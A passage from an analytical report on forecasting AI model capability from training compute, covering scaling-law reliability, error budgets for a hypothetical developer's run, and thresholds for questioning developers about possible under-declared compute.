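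OpenAI knew exactly how much compute each model had used and could keep the training method the same from one model to the next, but outsiders can do neither. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, show how much this control matters. They fitted a law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and used it to predict the loss of a model with 268 million, which took about 60 times as much compute as the largest model in the fit. The prediction was good, but only after they had tried 256 combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, at each size. With 16 combinations or fewer, they couldn't fit a reliable law.

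Small models were much more sensitive to these settings than large ones. If a rival tuned its flagship carefully but its small models hastily, the small models would therefore score lower than they could have. The fitted slope would then be too steep, and forecasts for larger runs would be too high.

Even the well-tuned laws disagreed far from the data. Fits to different samples of the training runs agreed closely near the scale of the trained models but gave very different values for the irreducible loss, which largely determines a distant forecast. When the researchers compared two model designs, which one appeared better at very large scale depended on whether they assumed the same irreducible loss for both. An analyst forecasting which of two rivals would lead after a thousandfold increase in compute has a similar problem.

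### Outsiders forecasting from public models

Ruan and colleagues also extrapolated a long way in their preregistered forecasts. They fitted their equations to models trained with at most 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, the compute used for Llama 2 7B, and later tested the forecasts on models as large as Llama 3.1 405B, which took over 400 times as much. Most of the forecasts held up, but they described the one for arithmetic word problems without step-by-step prompting as "a bit off".

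However, these forecasts started from a finished model's benchmark results. Forecasting directly from compute, as David Owen had done earlier in 2024, was usually less accurate, probably because model families differ in how efficiently they use compute. A developer offset corrects for part of that difference.

Compute alone gave reasonable forecasts of the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks. Ruan and colleagues suggest that averaging over many tasks removes some of the noise. If so, an index that combines dozens of benchmarks should be easier to forecast from compute than any single benchmark.

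Choshen and colleagues tried a method closer to the fit for Developer R. They took the relation between model size and loss from other families and estimated the rest from the family they wanted to predict. This worked very well for the OLMo family but badly for Meta's OPT models, where the error grew with the distance extrapolated.

| Target | Forecast from | Distance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
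| GPT-4's loss | OpenAI's small models | 10,000 times the compute | very small |
| GPT-4 on HumanEval | OpenAI's small models | 1,000 times the compute | small, except on the easiest problems |
| Llama 3.1 405B on several tasks | its results on other benchmarks | over 400 times the compute | mostly small |
| OLMo 7B's loss | 1B models | 7 times the parameters | under 1% |
| OPT-175B's loss | 30B models | 6 times the parameters | 15% |
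| OPT-175B's loss | 13B models | 13 times the parameters | 25% |
| OPT-175B's loss | 8.7B models | 20 times the parameters | 37% |

An error of 37% is worse than the 18% that Choshen and colleagues got on average by assuming that a family's largest model would be no better than its smaller ones. A borrowed relation can therefore give a less accurate forecast than assuming no improvement with size, if the family doesn't follow that relation.

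Scores on individual tasks are harder to predict than loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed a very noisy trend or none. The results also depended on the details of the experiment. Two studies trained models on the same text and tested them on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, but one found a clean trend and the other found that scores rose and then fell.

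A model's answer to a multiple-choice question depends on how much probability it gives to the wrong options as well as the right one, according to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). Suppose a model gives the right option 30% probability and the likeliest wrong option 29%. A larger model that gives them 35% and 36% is better at recognising the right answer but gets the question wrong.

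The 39% figure probably understates how predictable a capability index is. Some of the irregular trends came from tasks on which small models barely beat chance, and an index averages over many tasks. The figure is still a good reason to distrust a forecast of how a rival's next model will score on a single test.

In the backtests in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), forecasts from compute were useful within about two orders of magnitude of the target model and unreliable beyond that. Forecasts over time have done reasonably well when earlier models had used similar amounts of compute. Zhang and colleagues checked their capability boundaries, which 98% of models should fall below, against models from the following three months. On four of six benchmarks, the share of models below the boundary was within two percentage points of 98%. But they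 tested only amounts of compute that both periods covered, so this doesn't show that the boundary would hold for a larger training run.

Data are scarcest for the capabilities that governments worry about most. METR measures a model's ability to do long tasks by its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, found only seven systems with both a time horizon and an estimate of training compute. Of the 27 closed systems in Costa's audit, 19 had no compute estimate, and none of the 35 open-weight systems had a time horizon.

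### The forecast for Developer R

The forecast for R's run of 10²⁶ FLOP has three parts. The field's line gives 130 points at that compute. R's pooled offset, which the analyst estimated from its three released models, adds 4.5. If compute efficiency improves threefold in the year between those models and the new run, that adds 15 × log₁₀ 3, or 7.2 points. The forecast is therefore

130 + 4.5 + 7.2 = 141.7

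The forecast has three sources of error. The offset has a standard error of 3 points, as calculated earlier. A single model typically falls 6 points above or below its developer's line. Suppose the standard error for drift is 4.5 points, equivalent to a factor of two in compute. One standard error either way then covers yearly gains from 1.5-fold to sixfold.

The last error comes from the slope. Suppose the field's slope of 15 points per tenfold increase in compute has a standard error of 1.5 points. The new run uses one and a half orders of magnitude more compute than R's middle model, so the slope contributes an error of 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 points, to the forecast.

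If the four errors are independent, their squares add up:

√(3² + 6² + 4.5² + 2.25²) ≈ 8.4 points

For a normal distribution, 90% of outcomes fall within 1.645 standard errors of the centre, so the range is 13.8 points either way, from about 128 to 155.5. At 15 points per tenfold increase in effective compute, 13.8 points corresponds to a factor of about 8 in each direction.

A rough conversion shows what this means for real tasks. Ho and colleagues found that time horizons grew exponentially with their capability score:

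time horizon = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

Combined with the average LLaMA slope of 0.168, this means that a factor of 8 in effective compute changes the time horizon by a factor of about 3.7. If the central forecast is that R's model can do tasks that take a person ten hours, the range runs from under three hours to about 37. Both relations have their own errors, so the true range is wider.

This range is wide even compared with that of a three-year forecast. Ho and colleagues extrapolated the best score from any developer three years ahead and got a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The top of their interval is about 12 times the bottom, compared with about 14 times for R after only one year. Their interval is narrower because it covers only the uncertainty in the frontier's average trend and leaves out the scatter of individual models, which is the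 largest source of error for R. They also call their forecast naive, because it ignores whatever has been driving the trend.

### What would make the range narrower?

The four errors contribute very unequally, as the squares show.

| Source of error | Standard error (points) | Share of the total variance | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scatter of a single model | 6 | 51% | a less noisy capability score |
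| Drift over the year | 4.5 | 29% | more recent models from R |
| R's offset | 3 | 13% | more models from R |
| Slope | 2.25 | 7% | more developers' models, or a larger one from R |

Seven more models from the same period as the first three would reduce the offset's standard error from 3 points to 1.8, but would only narrow the 90% range from ±13.8 to ±13.2. Newer models would narrow it more. If R's three models were three months old instead of a year old, the drift error would fall to about 1.1 points and the range to ±11.8.

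Individual models scatter around their developer's line, which limits how precise any forecast can be. An analyst who knew R's line exactly would still have a forecast range of ±9.9 points, or a factor of 4.5 in compute. Part of the scatter is error in measuring capability, which better tests could reduce. The rest comes from training runs turning out better or worse than their developer's average.

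The scatter may also be larger than 6 points. If we use the spreads that Mertens and colleagues measured between and within developers, the central forecast hardly changes, at 140.9, but the range grows to ±18.9 points, or a factor of 18 in compute. Their figures come from one benchmark and mostly from modified open models, so the right range for a frontier developer's index score is probably wider than the one based on 6-point scatter but narrower than ±18.9.

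Borrowing the field's slope narrows the range a lot. With R's own fitted slope, which has a standard error of 8.5 points per tenfold increase, the range would be about ±25 points. But R's true slope may differ from the field's. Ho and colleagues' slopes for three generations of LLaMA varied by about 25% around their average. If developers' true slopes vary that much, the slope error for R's run rises from 2.25 points to 5.6, and the range grows to about ±16. That range is likely too wide, because some of the variation between the LLaMA slopes is noise.

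Some evidence suggests that developers share a slope. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, compared training compute with time horizons, mostly estimated from benchmark scores, in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Over about four orders of magnitude of compute, a single slope accounted for 91% of the variation that remained after they allowed for differences in height between the two families' lines. The largest models fell somewhat below the line. One possible reason is that Meta trained its large and small Llama models on the same text, so the ratio of training text to parameters fell as the models grew. Adjusting for this raised the figure to 95%. With only two families, it is hard to be sure the flattening came from how the developers trained those models.

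Their model also applies to drift under an agreement, because it treats compute for experiments as the limit on how fast methods improve. Halving the growth rate of that compute would therefore halve the growth rate of efficiency. R's threefold yearly gain would become 1.7-fold, and the central forecast would fall by 3.6 points to 138.1. The model assumes that researchers' time isn't the main constraint and that AI systems doing the research don't cause runaway progress. If either assumption is wrong, R could keep improving quickly on the same hardware.

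The range of ±13.8 points doesn't account for a possible change in the share of compute that R spends on RL post-training. In the earlier two-input example, two runs with equal total compute differed by 13 points because the developer split that compute differently between pretraining and RL. If uncertainty about the split added 6 points of standard error, the range would grow to ±17, or a factor of 13 in compute. An analyst who thinks a jump is likely should also extend the upper end further than the lower one.

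### Larger runs

According to the formula, forecasting an even larger run adds little error, because only the slope error grows with distance and it starts small. But the formula holds only if the line stays straight. Mertens and colleagues found that the slope for larger models was about 60% of the slope for all models. If R's slope fell from 15 to 9 above 10²⁵ FLOP, the forecast would be too high by 6 points for each further factor of ten in compute.

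| Declared run (FLOP) | 90% range if the line stays straight | Error if the slope falls to 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | ±13.8 | 6 too high |
| 10²⁷ | ±14.6 | 12 too high |
| 10²⁸ | ±15.8 | 18 too high |

A bend of this size stays well within the range at 10²⁶ FLOP. At 10²⁸, it would put even the expected score below the bottom of the range, and an analyst could not have predicted it from R's released models. This fits the backtests, where forecasts stopped being useful after about two orders of magnitude. An analyst should probably extrapolate only one order of magnitude beyond the largest calibration point, or two at most, until R releases another model.

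### From a score back to compute

Now suppose that R releases a model that year and it scores 150. With the offset and the year's progress included, R's line is

S = 111.7 + 15(log₁₀ C − 24)

Setting S to 150 gives log₁₀ C = 24 + 38.3/15, or about 26.55, so training the model appears to have used 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A factor of 8 either way gives a range from roughly 4 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

If R declared that the run used 10²⁶ FLOP, that figure would be well inside the range, even though the estimate from the curve is 3.6 times as high. The model scored 8.3 points above the forecast, which is almost exactly one standard error, and an honest developer would get a score at least that high about one time in six. The score alone therefore doesn't show that R carried out an undeclared training run or used more compute than it declared.

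If an analyst initially thought there was a 5% chance that R had under-reported its compute, a score of 150 should raise that to 8% at most. The amount of compute that best fits this score is 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the score is only about 1.6 times as likely if R used that amount as it is if R used 10²⁶ FLOP.

### How large a surprise is worth asking about?

The right threshold for asking a developer to explain a high score depends on how many runs the analyst is checking and how much harm a false alarm would do. One option is to ask whenever a model scores above the 90% range, which for R means above 155.5. An honest developer's models would do so 5% of the time, so an agreement covering 20 declared runs a year would produce about one false alarm a year. A threshold of two standard errors above the forecast, or 158.5 for R, would produce about one every two years.

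A higher threshold also misses more real violations. The table shows how often R would exceed each threshold if it declared 10²⁶ FLOP but used more, assuming a standard error of 8.4 points throughout.

| Actual compute (FLOP) | Expected score | Chance of scoring above 155.5 | Chance of scoring above 158.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ (honest) | 141.7 | 5% | 2% |
| 3 × 10²⁶ | 148.9 | 21% | 13% |
| 10²⁷ | 156.7 | 56% | 42% |
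| 3 × 10²⁷ | 163.9 | 84% | 74% |

A developer that used three times its declared compute would usually go undetected under either threshold. At ten times the declared compute, the chance of detection would be roughly even, and only a larger violation would be detected reliably.

A question does much less harm than an accusation, so the lower threshold seems reasonable for a question and the higher one for anything more serious. R could answer by showing how it divided its compute between pretraining and RL, or by training a small model with the new method while inspectors watched. If the small model also beat the old line by a wide margin, a better method would be the more likely explanation, although a better method could fail this test if it helps mainly in large runs.

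Waiting for more releases adds only slightly to the evidence from one. Suppose R releases three models that year, each 8.3 points above its forecast. Averaging the results partly cancels their individual scatter, but they share the errors in R's offset, the year's drift and, if the models are about the same size, the slope. The standard error of their average is still 6.8 points, compared with 8.4 for one model. The three results could also simply mean that R's methods improved faster than the analyst had assumed.
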